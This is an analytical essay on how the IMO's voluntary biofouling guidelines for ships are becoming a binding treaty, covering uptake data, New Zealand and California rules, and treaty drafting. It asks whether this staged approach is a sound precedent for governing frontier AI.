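# From biofouling guidelines to a binding treaty: is the IMO's staged approach a precedent for AI governance?

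## Background: biofouling, the IMO and the argument from precedent

Biofouling is the build-up of organisms such as algae, barnacles and mussels on the underwater parts of a ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates international shipping, adopted voluntary guidelines on biofouling in 2011 and revised them in 2023. In April 2025 its member states decided to develop binding rules as well. One proposal for governing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems follows the same order, with guidance first and law later. How well the shipping case supports this approach depends on what happened at the IMO, how often guidance elsewhere has turned into law, and how much AI development has in common with running ships.

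### Why fouled hulls matter

Organisms that settle on a ship's hull in one port can travel to another and establish themselves there. This build-up, called biofouling, is one of the two main ways ships spread invasive species, according to *2023 IMO Biofouling Guidelines* (2023), an account by GloFouling Partnerships, an international project that helps countries manage the problem. The other is ballast water, the seawater that ships take on for stability and discharge later.

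Canada, Fiji, Finland, France, Mexico, Norway, Peru and the Republic of Korea set out the evidence of harm in *Development of a legally binding framework* (2024), their proposal asking the IMO for binding rules. They relied on a study by two Norwegian research institutes, SINTEF Ocean and NIVA, which filtered a world register of introduced marine species and found 82 that are invasive and have probably travelled on hulls. The eight governments regard 82 as a large underestimate because the filtering removed brackish-water species and the list contains no microorganisms. The institutes also searched the literature for damage and found that economic losses, for instance to fisheries, aquaculture and tourism, were better documented than harm to human health and safety. Norway's environment ministry commissioned the study and Norway co-sponsored the proposal, so the figures come from advocates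 of a treaty, but the register is public and others can repeat the filtering.

Fouling also roughens the hull, which increases drag and fuel use, so shipowners have their own reason to keep hulls clean. IMO reports that slime half a millimetre thick, on up to half of the hull, could raise a ship's greenhouse gas emissions by 25 to 30 per cent, depending on the ship. The eight governments cite an estimate that a bulk carrier in equatorial waters can save a net $6.5 million over five years by cleaning its hull and propeller proactively rather than never.

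That reason covers only part of the problem, because the owner (or whoever charters the ship) pays for the fuel, while the damage from an invasive mussel falls on fish farms and harbours elsewhere. Cleaning a hull in the water can make things worse if nobody captures what comes off. The eight governments expected the IMO's own rule on ships' carbon intensity to lead to more cleaning, and so to a higher risk of spreading species, unless it was accompanied by rules on biofouling.

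### Who writes the rules for ships, and who enforces them

The IMO has 176 member states, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and a secretariat of about 300 people. The states write the rules. Two bodies, both open to all member states, handle most of the work on biofouling. The Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC) adopts guidelines and steers work on environmental treaties, and the Sub-Committee on Pollution Prevention and Response (PPR) does the technical drafting for it. Under the biofouling instructions in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-fourth session* (2026), MEPC tells PPR what to draft and which questions to consider, and PPR must return a finished draft, with 2029 as the target year.

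The IMO has no power to enforce treaties, as IMO's *Conventions* states. Governments enforce them. The flag State, the country where the owner has registered the ship, has the primary duty to enforce the rules on that ship, including on the high seas, and sets the penalties. It must first write the treaty into its national law.

Some flag States do this much better than others. IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination* points to casualty rates and detention records, which differ sharply between flags with experienced surveyors and flags without them. The remedy is port State control, in which countries inspect foreign ships that enter their ports. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner has fixed the faults. An owner who chooses a lenient register still faces these inspections, because the ship has to call at ports. Governments meant the inspections as a back-up to the flag State,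 but by the IMO's account they have proved "extremely effective", and nine regional agreements now cover them.

### Soft law, hard law and the word "adopted"

Soft law consists of written standards that states or firms have no legal duty to follow. Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as a statute or a treaty in force. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen define soft law more broadly, as any mechanism that steers AI towards ethically desirable goals, including insurance requirements and laboratory procedures. The narrower definition is more useful for a comparison with the IMO, because the IMO's guidelines are written texts with a known date and author.

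*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats the difference between hard and soft law as one of degree. It defines fully hard law as combining a binding obligation, precise wording and the delegation of authority to a third party, and an arrangement becomes softer as any of the three weakens. By that measure even an IMO treaty in force is a little soft, because the IMO cannot compel anyone to comply, although the obligation is binding and the wording can be very exact.

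The IMO uses "adopted" for both voluntary guidelines and binding treaties, which can mislead newcomers. MEPC adopted the revised biofouling guidelines in July 2023, but they remained voluntary. States do not become parties to guidelines, so the guidelines have no date of entry into force, and flag States have no treaty duty to enforce them.

Adoption of a treaty is the formal agreement of its text, which does not yet bind any state. Entry into force is the date on which the treaty begins to bind the states that have joined it. States adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention, the IMO's treaty on the other main route for invasive species, in 2004, but it did not enter into force until 8 September 2017, according to IMO. Full enforcement takes longer still. Governments agreed to hold back certain penalties while they gathered experience with the rules, and in *IMO MEPC 84* the ship-classification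 company DNV expected that phase to last until about spring 2028. A certificate also does not prove that a ship's ballast water is clean. In Riviera's *MEPC 83 sets course for stricter ballast water and biosecurity compliance*, a manager at the testing company SGS said that 30 per cent of vessels still miss the discharge standard, although flag State and port State data suggest high compliance. The 30 per cent figure comes from one person at a company that sells testing, but it gives a sense of the possible gap between certification and compliance.

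Approval is an even earlier step than adoption. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework for shipping emissions, but that October states postponed its adoption. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that MEPC's December 2026 session ended without adoption and with plans to negotiate a new text. MEPC approved the work on biofouling at the same April 2025 meeting. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025) lists the decision as approval of a "new output", the organisation's term for a new item of work, which meant that drafting could start.

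### Hardening, and two things that resemble it

Hardening is when the content of a non-binding standard becomes legally binding. The Peace Palace Library's *Soft law*, a guide to legal research, names two routes at the international level: states write the standard into a treaty, or it becomes customary law, the rules that grow out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. A legislature can also copy a standard into a statute.

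Staged governance means starting with non-binding standards and moving to binding ones later, whether or not anyone planned the later stage. The IMO has planned it in at least one case, setting out to adopt a non-mandatory code for ships that operate without a crew and then to develop a mandatory one. On biofouling, by contrast, GloFouling Partnerships reports that member states agreed, in connection with the 2011 guidelines, that they might review the text if its implementation proved insufficient. A review can lead to a treaty, but it can also lead to better guidelines, as this one did in 2023.

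Many IMO guidelines never hardened into binding rules, because the binding rule came first. The Ballast Water Management Convention requires ships to carry a management plan, and a separate set of IMO guidelines explains how to prepare one. MEPC revised those guidelines in 2026, nine years after the treaty entered into force. The biofouling treaty will probably have such guidelines too, since MEPC has told PPR to draft whatever guidelines the binding framework needs. Counting every IMO guideline that accompanies a treaty as a case of hardening would therefore give far too high a number.

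Voluntary compliance can also be mistaken for a binding rule. Shipowners already apply the 2023 biofouling guidelines, and four industry associations described their members' practical experience to PPR in ICS, BIMCO, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO's *Implementation of the 2023 Biofouling Guidelines by ships* (2026). But even widespread compliance with a guideline does not by itself create a treaty duty. The Hong Kong Convention, the IMO's treaty on ship recycling, illustrates the difference. States adopted it in May 2009 and it took effect on 26 June 2025, but IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* (2025) notes that several ship-recycling nations had already been applying its technical standards voluntarily. A recycling yard in one of those countries might have worked in much the same way before and after that date, but entry into force changed the legal position of the states that had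 joined, and therefore the consequences a yard could face if it stopped meeting the standards.

### Frontier AI and the soft-law-first approach

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, unlike systems built for a single job, such as reading X-rays. A model can leave the frontier without changing, because a rival developer has released a better one. A soft-law-first approach to frontier AI starts with standards that carry no legal penalty. Governments and international bodies issue some of these as principles or codes of conduct. Developers write others, above all safety frameworks, which are a company's written policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Binding rules are meant to come later and build on lessons from the voluntary stage.

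Two works on AI governance defend something close to this. Wallach and colleagues argue mainly from urgency. They would prefer a treaty but think governments are moving too slowly towards one, so they want soft-law mechanisms in place beforehand that "can be built on" if a treaty ever comes. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, argues mainly from the record of AI regulation itself, and holds that guidance on AI has already begun to turn into statute. Pasqua describes soft law as a "living laboratory" in which regulators can try out ideas such as risk assessments before they codify them, but warns that firms may ignore voluntary guidelines when commercial or political pressure is strong.

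### The argument from shipping

The argument from biofouling is a reconstruction, not the stated position of any author named so far. It has five premises.

1. **The IMO began with guidance on biofouling and is moving to binding law.** This is a claim about one case, and "moving to" is as far as it goes. In spring 2026, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session*, the committee agreed that the result should be a standalone instrument; the drafting continues.
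2. **Guidance of this kind tends to harden.** Here the claim is about frequency. It says that biofouling is typical, and that a good share of comparable non-binding standards later become binding.
3. **The guidance stage helps to bring about the binding stage.** Guidance might come before law without contributing to it. The premise requires that the treaty arrive sooner, or in better shape, than it would have done had nobody written guidelines.
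4. **The time the sequence takes is tolerable.** The biofouling problem reached the IMO formally in 2006, and a finished draft treaty is due in 2029. Whether a span like that is acceptable depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime, and on whether the clock stops at adoption, at entry into force or at enforcement.
5. **Frontier AI resembles shipping in the respects that matter.** Without this, the other four would be facts about ships.

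The conclusion is that AI governance can begin with voluntary standards and expect binding ones to follow.

An analogy like this supports a prediction only if the similarities are relevant to what it predicts. The fact that ships and data centres both use a lot of energy, for example, is no basis for inferring anything about treaties. The argument has to explain why guidance on biofouling led towards law, so that we can look for the same causes in AI. Several features of shipping may have contributed. Clean hulls save shipowners money. Ships move between countries with different biofouling requirements, and the eight governments argued that a single global rule would spare owners from dealing with these differences. The states that wrote the guidelines already had a standing body in which to write a treaty, and inspectors can check ships in port. If these features were the causes, the analogy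 holds only if frontier AI has counterparts to them. Differences unrelated to the causes, such as a hull being steel and a model being software, don't weaken the analogy unless they change what an inspector can check.

The choice of example may also bias the argument. Biofouling attracts attention as a precedent because its guidance is on the way to becoming law, and guidance that stayed voluntary for decades is much less likely to come up. A fair test of the second premise therefore has to include cases chosen without knowing how they ended.

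How much support the argument needs also depends on what "expect" means. A single completed example would nearly be enough to show that starting with voluntary standards does not rule out binding ones. But the argument needs all five premises to show that binding standards will probably follow, and soon enough to matter. A government that puts off a statute because it counts on company policies becoming binding later is relying on this stronger claim.

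## What the guidelines ask of ships and what they achieved while voluntary

Shipowners have had the voluntary guidelines for about fifteen years. A few surveys and inspection records give a rough idea of how many owners manage biofouling as the IMO recommends, but none shows how many invasions the guidelines prevented.

### From 2006 to the 2025 guidance on cleaning

According to GloFouling Partnerships, the spread of species on ships' hulls came formally before the IMO in 2006, and MEPC agreed a year later to write guidelines. MEPC adopted them in July 2011. In the resolution introducing IMO's *2011 Guidelines for the Control and Management of Ships' Biofouling* (2011), the committee asked member states to report any experience they gained.

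In June 2013 the IMO issued a method for evaluating the guidelines, so that states could collect comparable information on whether the guidelines were working. GloFouling Partnerships' *Existing regulations & requirements on biofouling* lists this method and reports that the evaluation found the impact of the 2011 guidelines insufficient, and that MEPC therefore decided in April 2018 to modify them. IMO's *2023 Guidelines for the Control and Management of Ships' Biofouling* (2023) instead describes that decision as the start of a review of uptake and effectiveness, as if the question was still open in 2018. GloFouling Partnerships may well be right, but it gives no figures for uptake or effectiveness, so it is unclear whether a tenth of the fleet or half of it was following the guidelines.

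PPR agreed in 2021 that the text needed revising, according to Riviera's *MEPC 80 biofouling and ballast water agreements* (2023). The problem was partly vagueness. ITF's *Report of IMO meetings 2021* (2021), written for an international federation of transport workers' unions, lists unsettled points that include who is responsible for cleaning and inspection, what "proactive cleaning" means and how to measure fouling on a numerical scale. The working group on the revision also had to recommend ways to increase uptake. According to Canada, Fiji, Finland, France, Mexico, Norway, Peru and the Republic of Korea, it proposed regulatory incentives and suggested that the IMO consider a process for making the guidelines binding. It did so before MEPC adopted the new voluntary version in July 2023 and revoked the old one.

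The 2023 guidelines left room for a separate document on cleaning hulls in the water, and the IMO issued one in April 2025. It was meant to cover the planning and reporting of cleaning, the testing of cleaning systems, inspections before and after the work, and checks on cleaning companies, according to Biosecurity NZ's *Vessel Biosecurity Quarterly* (2024), a newsletter from New Zealand's biosecurity agency. Some participants already expected parts of it to end up as general principles. Shortly before MEPC approved the guidance, BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, listed the questions that remained open: how to test whether a cleaning system suits a particular coating, how to check a system's performance in service, and how to inspect a hull in the water to decide whether it needs cleaning. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2026), has since added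 guidance on matching cleaning systems to coatings.

### What the 2023 text recommends, step by step

The guidelines address everyone from ship designers to recycling yards, but the shipowner and crew do most of the work. Every step below is a recommendation.

Under the guidelines, each ship should have its own biofouling management plan. The plan names the officer responsible, lists the ship's anti-fouling systems and where they are, records the speeds, temperatures and salinity that suit them, and sets the inspection schedule. It also includes contingency actions with specific triggers, such as a long idle period or a rise in fuel use. As an example, the IMO says that for some ships a speed loss of 1 to 3 per cent may indicate light fouling, and a larger loss may indicate a higher risk.

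The crew should use a **record book** to log every inspection, cleaning and repair, with dates and locations, and any time the ship was laid up or operating outside its normal pattern. The book should stay on board for the life of the ship. An inspector can use it to check whether the owner has followed the plan.

An anti-fouling system is a coating, other surface treatment or device that stops organisms from attaching to a ship. The IMO recommends one on every submerged surface where they might settle. The right choice depends on the ship's speed, routes, idle time and method of cleaning. The hardest places to protect are "niche areas" such as sea chests (the recesses through which a ship draws in seawater), thruster tunnels and rudder hinges. Growth is typically heavier there than on the flat hull, and it may not noticeably affect fuel use. An owner who cleans only to save fuel could therefore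 miss the places where organisms are most likely to travel.

The guidelines recommend a first inspection within 12 months of applying the anti-fouling system if the owner does not monitor the ship's performance, or within 18 months if monitoring shows that the system is working well. Later inspections should follow at least every 12 to 18 months, and more often where a surface has no anti-fouling system and is not cleaned regularly. After a system's expected lifetime, the recommended interval is one or two months. Someone who can give an impartial result should carry out scheduled inspections, but competent crew members can carry out those triggered by a contingency plan.

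The inspector estimates by eye how much of each area is covered by visible organisms and gives the area a fouling rating from 0 to 4. The IMO calls slime "microfouling" and visible plants and animals "macrofouling". If parts of an area differ, the whole area gets the highest rating found in it.

Proactive cleaning periodically removes slime before larger organisms can settle. Reactive cleaning removes growth that has already built up, either in dry dock or in the water with "capture", which means containing and collecting what comes off.

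| Rating | What the inspector sees | Macrofouling cover | Recommended cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean surface | None | None |
| 1 | Slime on part or all of the area | None | Proactive cleaning, with or without capture |
| 2 | Patches of organisms that do not wipe off easily by hand | 1–15% | Reactive cleaning with capture, and an earlier next inspection |
| 3 | Slime and multiple patches of organisms | 16–40% | As for 2 |
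| 4 | Large patches, or complete cover | 41–100% | As for 2 |

At ratings 2 to 4, the IMO also recommends dry-docking and a new anti-fouling system if the existing one has deteriorated significantly. Since the recommended cleaning is the same for all three ratings, the boundary between 1 and 2 matters most in practice. A good plan should help keep the ship at 1 or below.

Suppose a bulk carrier leaves dry dock in January 2025 with a new coating. The owner monitors the ship's fuel use, which stays normal, so the first inspection can wait until July 2026. A diver then finds slime on the flat hull, so the hull is rated 1. In the sea chests, barnacles cover about 10 per cent of one grating and 25 per cent of another. The gratings would rate 2 and 3 separately, so the sea chests as a whole are rated 3.

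The owner can have the slime cleaned off the flat hull without capturing the debris, where the local authority allows it. The sea chests need cleaning with capture, using equipment that suits the coating, to reach a fouling rating of 1 or lower. The cleaning company writes a report, the crew keep a copy on board and log the work, and the owner brings the next inspection forward. If the diver also had reason to suspect a problem with the coating, it would be in line with the guidelines to inspect twice a year until the next dry-docking.

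But if the port has no company that can capture the waste, and the charterer wants the ship to leave, the owner can postpone the cleaning and let the ship sail with its barnacles. The guidelines carry no penalty for this, and the consequences at the next port depend on that country's law.

### How many owners follow the guidelines

The most detailed figures on uptake come from BIMCO's third biofouling survey, launched in July 2024, a year after MEPC adopted the revised guidelines. Thirty companies gave usable answers. Together they own or operate 2,233 ships, roughly 4 per cent of the world's merchant fleet above 1,000 gross tonnage, and one company accounts for 728 of them. About 42 per cent of the companies, or about thirteen, had changed their approach in the previous two years specifically to align with the 2023 guidelines. Another 26 per cent had changed it mainly to improve fuel efficiency,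 and 29 per cent had not changed it. ICS, BIMCO, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO reported the 42 per cent to PPR as "nearly 50%".

Larger shares had the main elements in place. In BIMCO's survey, 77 per cent had ship-specific management plans, 74 per cent carried out regular inspections and 68 per cent kept a record book. The guidelines did not necessarily cause this behaviour, since a company may have started for other reasons. The figures also leave out large differences in practice. Thirteen companies did no in-water inspections, although the guidelines recommend them between dry-dockings. Only three companies said directly whether they captured the waste from cleaning, and two of them did not.

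The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. Companies chose whether to respond, and those that neglect their hulls had little reason to. Respondents described their own practices, and BIMCO did not check any hulls. BIMCO warns against inferring an industry-wide trend from such a small sample.

Willing owners can also find the guidelines hard to follow. Respondents named port approvals and local restrictions as the most frequent barriers to hull cleaning. The four associations told PPR that proactive cleaning systems were not yet available at the commercial scale needed, that dry docks commonly have lead times of three to six months, and that there was a shortage of competent inspectors. Making the guidelines binding would not remove these obstacles by itself, though the eight governments expect a clear timetable to ease the shortage of cleaning companies.

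### What a binding version might achieve

*Spread of invasive species via biofouling of marine vessels* (Piarulli, Floerl and colleagues, 2024) is the SINTEF Ocean and NIVA assessment that listed 82 invasive species, mostly worms, molluscs and crustaceans such as crabs and barnacles. It found that the 2023 measures have strong potential to prevent further spread. But Piarulli and colleagues thought voluntary adherence was unlikely to realise this potential, and that doing so would take "some level of regulation" by a meaningful proportion of maritime nations.

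According to the eight governments, the assessment concluded that mandatory requirements could have a strong effect if they covered how, where and how often ships clean, what happens to the waste, and how owners plan and record the work. It also found that the full benefit depends on better ways to clean niche areas, and that poor cleaning can impair the coating. A rule that only made owners clean more often could therefore be counterproductive.

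This is an expert forecast rather than a measured effect. The researchers did not compare ships under mandatory rules with ships under voluntary ones. The list of 82 species does not count invasions since 2011, so it cannot show whether the spread slowed after the guidelines appeared. Two members of the team write in *Bridging science and policy* (Piarulli and Hakvåg, 2025) that the goal was to gather evidence to support mandatory international rules, which is a good reason to look at places where binding rules already exist.

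### Binding rules in New Zealand and California

Several governments have adopted or drafted their own rules without a treaty. Since June 2022, Australia has required ships to report before arrival how they manage biofouling. Norway has drafted rules for ships arriving from abroad and revised them after a first consultation (Norwegian Maritime Authority, 2025). New Zealand and California have had binding rules for longer and have published how many ships failed to meet them.

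New Zealand was the first country to introduce a national biofouling standard, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Cruise ships cleaner over the past summer season*. The ministry issued the *Craft Risk Management Standard* in 2014, but it was due to take effect on 15 May 2018, which gave owners four years to prepare. A revised standard replaced it in October 2023. All ships must provide evidence of biofouling management before they arrive, according to the ministry's *Biofouling management*. If the evidence is inadequate, officials can ask for more or have divers inspect the ship.

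A ship that fails must deal with the fouling or leave. Large ships have little choice but to leave, because the only treatment the Ministry for Primary Industries has approved is out of the water, and the country has no large dry docks. Officials adjust their response to the risk, letting some ships complete their planned route and requiring others to leave within 24 hours. *Fouling up Down Under* (2025), by the marine insurer Gard, describes a ship that New Zealand rejected on its way from Malaysia. The owners diverted it to Australia for cleaning. It arrived three weeks late, and the charterers had to arrange other business.

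In 2023, Biosecurity NZ issued 125 notices of direction, which are formal orders to ships that have not shown that they comply. Gard puts the 2023 figure at 119 and reports a fall to 86 in 2024. Either way, the number dropped by more than a quarter. These counts are not a failure rate, because officials choose which ships to assess partly by risk and by the time since their last assessment. Fewer notices could mean cleaner ships or fewer assessments.

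Biosecurity NZ reports that 49 of the 54 cruise ships that arrived in the 2023–24 season complied, and that failures fell from 11 the season before to five. But the rules changed between the two seasons. Most cruise ships had been unable to meet the general requirements because of their unusual patterns of operation, so the revised standard included a section for them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a rule that was easier to meet.

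California's biofouling regulations took effect on 1 October 2017, as announced in the California State Lands Commission's *Biofouling Management Regulations to Minimize the Transport of Nonindigenous Species* (2017). The commission's *Staff Report No. 81* (2019) describes the state as building on the momentum of the IMO's voluntary guidelines. Gard's *California provides clarity on its biofouling regulations* (2018) reports that the commission does not regard the flag State's international anti-fouling certificate as enough to show that a coating prevents the spread of species.

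In 2022 and 2023, inspectors checked 2,194 ships against the biofouling rules and found 348 non-compliant, or 16 per cent, according to the California State Lands Commission's *Staff Report 65* (2024). Ships that fail have 60 days to correct the problem, and inspectors found 18 still non-compliant after that period. The other 330 may not all have complied, since some may not have returned to California or been inspected again.

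Even binding rules can have weak penalties and an uncertain future. In December 2024 the commission's staff were still preparing to add a process for biofouling violations to its enforcement regulations. A 2018 federal law will also stop states from setting stricter standards than the national ones once the US Coast Guard completes its own rules. The commission thought those rules could take several more years.

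### What the comparison cannot show

In California, 84 per cent of the ships inspected complied, while 77 per cent of the companies in BIMCO's survey had management plans. The difference doesn't measure what binding rules add, because California counted ships and BIMCO counted companies. A management plan is also only one part of good practice. California's inspectors verified compliance themselves, but they concentrated on ships they considered a high priority, so the 16 per cent that failed may overstate the failure rate among all arrivals.

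None of these figures measure how many organisms reached a harbour and survived. Eight surveys of California's waters between 2020 and 2023 found no introduced species new to the state, but they found 13 in parts of the state where nobody had recorded them before. This is mildly encouraging, but there is no similar coast without binding rules to compare it with. Species also arrive in ballast water, which makes the results harder to interpret. In October 2024 California found golden mussels near the port of Stockton, the first known discovery of the species in North America. The commission thinks a ship probably brought them in its ballast water, which California has regulated for much longer than biofouling.

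A better test would compare fouling on similar ships before and after a rule took effect, at ports with and without the rule. Without such data, the clearest advantage of the binding rules is that someone has to check whether ships comply. In New Zealand and California, officials identify ships that don't comply and can require their owners to act. Under the IMO guidelines alone, a ship with a rating of 3 can continue its voyage without anyone outside the company knowing. GESAMP, a scientific group that advises the United Nations on the marine environment, also considers adequate monitoring necessary for effective regulation.

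The effects of the voluntary guidelines are also hard to separate from those of binding rules, because the same ships sail under both. A ship that prepares a management plan for a visit to Auckland still has that plan when it calls at a port with no biofouling rules. The four shipowner associations acknowledge that many owners adopted plans and record books either to follow the 2023 guidelines or to comply with regional rules. Some of the uptake in BIMCO's survey may therefore result from binding law in a few places, and the survey gives no way to tell how much.

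## The 2025 decision and the treaty being drafted

In December 2024, seventeen months after MEPC adopted the revised guidelines, Canada, Fiji, Finland, France, Mexico, Norway, Peru and the Republic of Korea asked it to start work on binding rules. MEPC agreed in April 2025. Since then its members have decided what kind of legal instrument they want, but very little of what it will contain.

### The case the eight governments made

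The eight governments expected the 2023 guidelines to have a "relatively limited" effect while they remained voluntary. The governments gave no figures for uptake, and the guidelines were too new for anyone to have measured their effect. They relied on the working group that had already suggested a binding process, and on the forecast by SINTEF Ocean and NIVA. Their claim is therefore a judgement, though the IMO's experience with the 2011 guidelines supports it.

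They also warned that without a treaty the patchwork of national and local rules would grow, making it harder for shipowners to know whether a ship that meets one port's rules will meet the next port's. Norway, one of the eight, has been working on its own regulations since 2021. The Norwegian Maritime Authority expects them to be stricter than the IMO guidelines and to include powers to order the removal of fouling. For shipowners, the alternative to a treaty is therefore a growing number of national rules rather than purely voluntary guidelines. Partly for this reason, *Comments on the potential form of the legally binding framework* (2025), by the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), a global association of shipowners, welcomed the decision to draft binding rules.

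A third argument was that mandatory rules would let shipowners compete on equal terms. Under voluntary guidelines, an owner who pays for inspections and for capturing waste competes with owners who pay for neither. The eight governments called the benefits of equal rules "unquestioned" but did not estimate the cost difference. Regular cleaning of the flat hull saves fuel, so the disadvantage is more likely to come from maintaining niche areas such as sea chests.

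They argued that climate rules would increase hull cleaning, and so the spread of species. This argument relied on both the existing carbon intensity rule and the greenhouse gas measures then under negotiation. Those measures have since stalled, which weakens the argument, but the existing rule still supports it.

In the 2022 Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, governments set a target of cutting the rate at which invasive species arrive and establish themselves by at least half by 2030. The eight governments said binding rules on biofouling were urgently needed to meet it. But they proposed to finish the draft only in 2029, and they acknowledged that the rules would take longer to enter into force and start working. A treaty on that schedule can do little to help meet the 2030 target unless shipowners change their practices in anticipation.

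The proposal also listed the paperwork a treaty would bring. Every ship would have to keep a biofouling record book, and cleaning and inspection companies would need approvals. Ports might have to record the permits they give to cleaning companies and any accidental release of waste. Governments could use an IMO database to report which ports offer cleaning and which products have test certificates.

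### From the proposal to a mandate

The committee approved the work as a new output at MEPC 83, its April 2025 session, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025). It also approved the terms of reference in principle. The output is the development of a "legally binding framework", which left open whether the rules would form a new treaty or part of an existing one. The committee put the work on its post-biennial agenda, to begin after the two-year programme then under way.

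DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Pollution Prevention and Response (PPR 13)* (2026) reports that PPR first discussed the framework at its thirteenth session (PPR 13), from 9 to 13 February 2026. Delegates agreed to recommend a standalone instrument over the other legal forms available. BIMCO's *IMO takes a step closer to a standalone legal instrument on biofouling* (2026) describes clear support for this option. PPR also assigned the next stage to a correspondence group, in which delegations work on a text between sessions. The group is to agree on objectives first, then outline the instrument with a list of its articles, regulations and appendices, and finally list the guidelines needed to support it. It will draft some of the provisions only "if time allows".

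MEPC 84 met from 27 April to 1 May 2026 and accepted the recommendation. According to IMO's report of the session, the committee noted support at PPR 13 for the view that a standalone instrument had greater benefits than an amendment. MEPC 84 also fully approved the terms of reference, in which PPR had changed only the title and number of the 2025 guidance on in-water cleaning.

There was little reason to expect another decision at MEPC 85, held from 30 November to 4 December 2026. When MEPC meets twice in a year, normally only one session considers PPR's report. MEPC 84 had already done so, and PPR had not met since. The first press accounts of MEPC 85, by Gao and in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), are about the climate rules. Unless the official report shows otherwise, the mandate from the spring stands.

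### Why a separate treaty

Amending an existing treaty might have been quicker than drafting a new one. Japan and Norway set out the options in a joint submission to PPR 13, in which they considered three IMO treaties. *IMO biofouling regulation*, an article by the marine equipment supplier Evac, describes the submission in some detail.

The Ballast Water Management Convention was the closest in purpose, because it already deals with the transfer of harmful organisms and uses management plans, record books and certificates. But extending it to hulls would mean rewriting its articles, annex and title, and adding a structure that lets states accept the ballast water rules, the biofouling rules or both.

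The Anti-Fouling Systems Convention restricts harmful substances in the coatings that keep hulls clean. Its preamble recognises that these coatings help prevent the spread of organisms, but adding duties to inspect and clean ships would take the treaty well beyond its present scope.

Japan and Norway saw most promise in MARPOL, the IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships. Its Annex VI covers air pollution and energy efficiency, and guidelines under it already recommend regular hull inspection and cleaning. States could add a brief requirement to keep hulls clean and put the technical detail in a separate Biofouling Code. This route was attractive for its speed, since amendments to Annex VI take effect on a set date unless enough states object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. The amendments would also automatically cover the great majority of the world's fleet. IMO expected the Net-Zero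 Framework, another amendment to Annex VI, to enter into force only 16 months after adoption. However, Japan and Norway did not go as far as recommending this route.

The Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and two industry bodies, the World Coatings Council and BEMA, argued for a standalone instrument. According to Evac, they thought the ballast water treaty was the best of the existing treaties but still a poor choice. Ballast water is contained, so inspectors can sample it and ships can treat it, whereas fouling grows on outside surfaces always exposed to the sea, and controlling it involves decisions about when, where and how to clean. They also wanted the rules to cover cleaning companies, their equipment and the handling of captured waste in ports. The ballast water treaty was already under review, and adding biofouling could have delayed the work by years.

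ICS took the same side and argued against each alternative. It said that combining ballast water and biofouling would confuse the people who have to comply, since the two need different management. It also said that expanding the anti-fouling treaty would create legal inconsistencies, because inspection and cleaning go far beyond the choice of coating. It objected to using MARPOL because that treaty exists to control discharges of harmful substances, not to stop species from spreading.

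The reply on MARPOL is weaker than the other two, because Annex VI already regulates how efficiently ships operate. A better objection is that an owner could satisfy an efficiency-based clean-hull rule with a smooth hull and still have barnacles in the sea chests. The proposed code might have closed that gap, but the gap shows why rules about species fit awkwardly in a treaty about fuel.

States gained a clearer scope by choosing a standalone instrument, but they gave up tacit acceptance and will have to wait for enough countries to join before it takes effect.

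### Norway's draft provisions

Norway made a separate submission on what the rules should contain, whichever treaty they ended up in. It is the clearest available indication of how the guidelines might become law. According to ICS's *Comments on the application of goal-based standards* (2025), Norway took its draft requirements directly from the 2023 guidelines and the guidance on in-water cleaning.

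Norway's draft, as Evac describes it, would require every ship covered to carry a management plan and a record book, and the owner to arrange inspections that keep fouling at or below a set rating. The limit for normal operation would be a rating of 1, meaning slime only. A rating of 2 would trigger more frequent inspection and cleaning. Riviera's *Shipping on course for biofouling rules* adds that Norway drafted a form for an International Biofouling Management Certificate, which would fit into the existing system of surveys and certificates.

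When fouling exceeds the agreed limit, cleaning companies would have to capture what they remove, return the surface to a low fouling rating and avoid visible damage to the coating. National authorities would approve types of cleaning equipment, and ports would have to provide facilities for the waste. Norway also proposed "biosafety areas", where stricter inspection and cleaning rules would apply and governments could activate temporary measures when a new risk appeared.

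Much of the draft turns existing recommendations into duties. The provisions on approving cleaning equipment and the duties on ports go further, because they deal with the supply of cleaning as well as the demand for it. But the draft is one country's proposal, and PPR has not agreed to its provisions.

### What shipowners dispute

The main shipowner associations do not oppose a treaty. Their objections concern what it would require and how soon.

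Delay is the largest worry. ICS, BIMCO, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO told PPR that if a treaty required frequent cleaning but only a few ports allowed it, ships would queue at those ports and the delays would spread through supply chains. Some ships might have to divert to an approved facility, losing the fuel savings that make cleaning worthwhile today. Inspections could cause a similar problem because they need clear water, divers or underwater vehicles, and competent people. The four associations feared that only a few states could carry them out, which could undermine a global regime.

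They therefore asked for inspections based on risk instead of fixed intervals. A ship whose performance data suggest a clean hull would need fewer inspections, and underwater surveys that owners already arrange for other purposes should count. They also wanted separate rules for new and existing ships, because better-designed niche areas will not help ships already at sea, and suggested a phase-in period while companies build up enough cleaning systems with capture. The requests are practical and the shortages behind them are real, but each would make the treaty less demanding or slower to take effect.

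The permitted level of fouling is also disputed. BIMCO warned that too low a limit would cause significant disruption. In comments on Norway's planned national regulations, ICS (2025) accepted a ban on visible organisms on the hull but proposed allowing a rating of up to 2 in niche areas. A sea chest with barnacles over a tenth of its grating would meet that limit but exceed the limit of 1 in Norway's draft for the IMO. ICS regards zero growth in niche areas as technically unachievable at present. That may be right, but organisms are most likely to travel in these areas, so a concession there would do more harm than the same concession on the flat hull.

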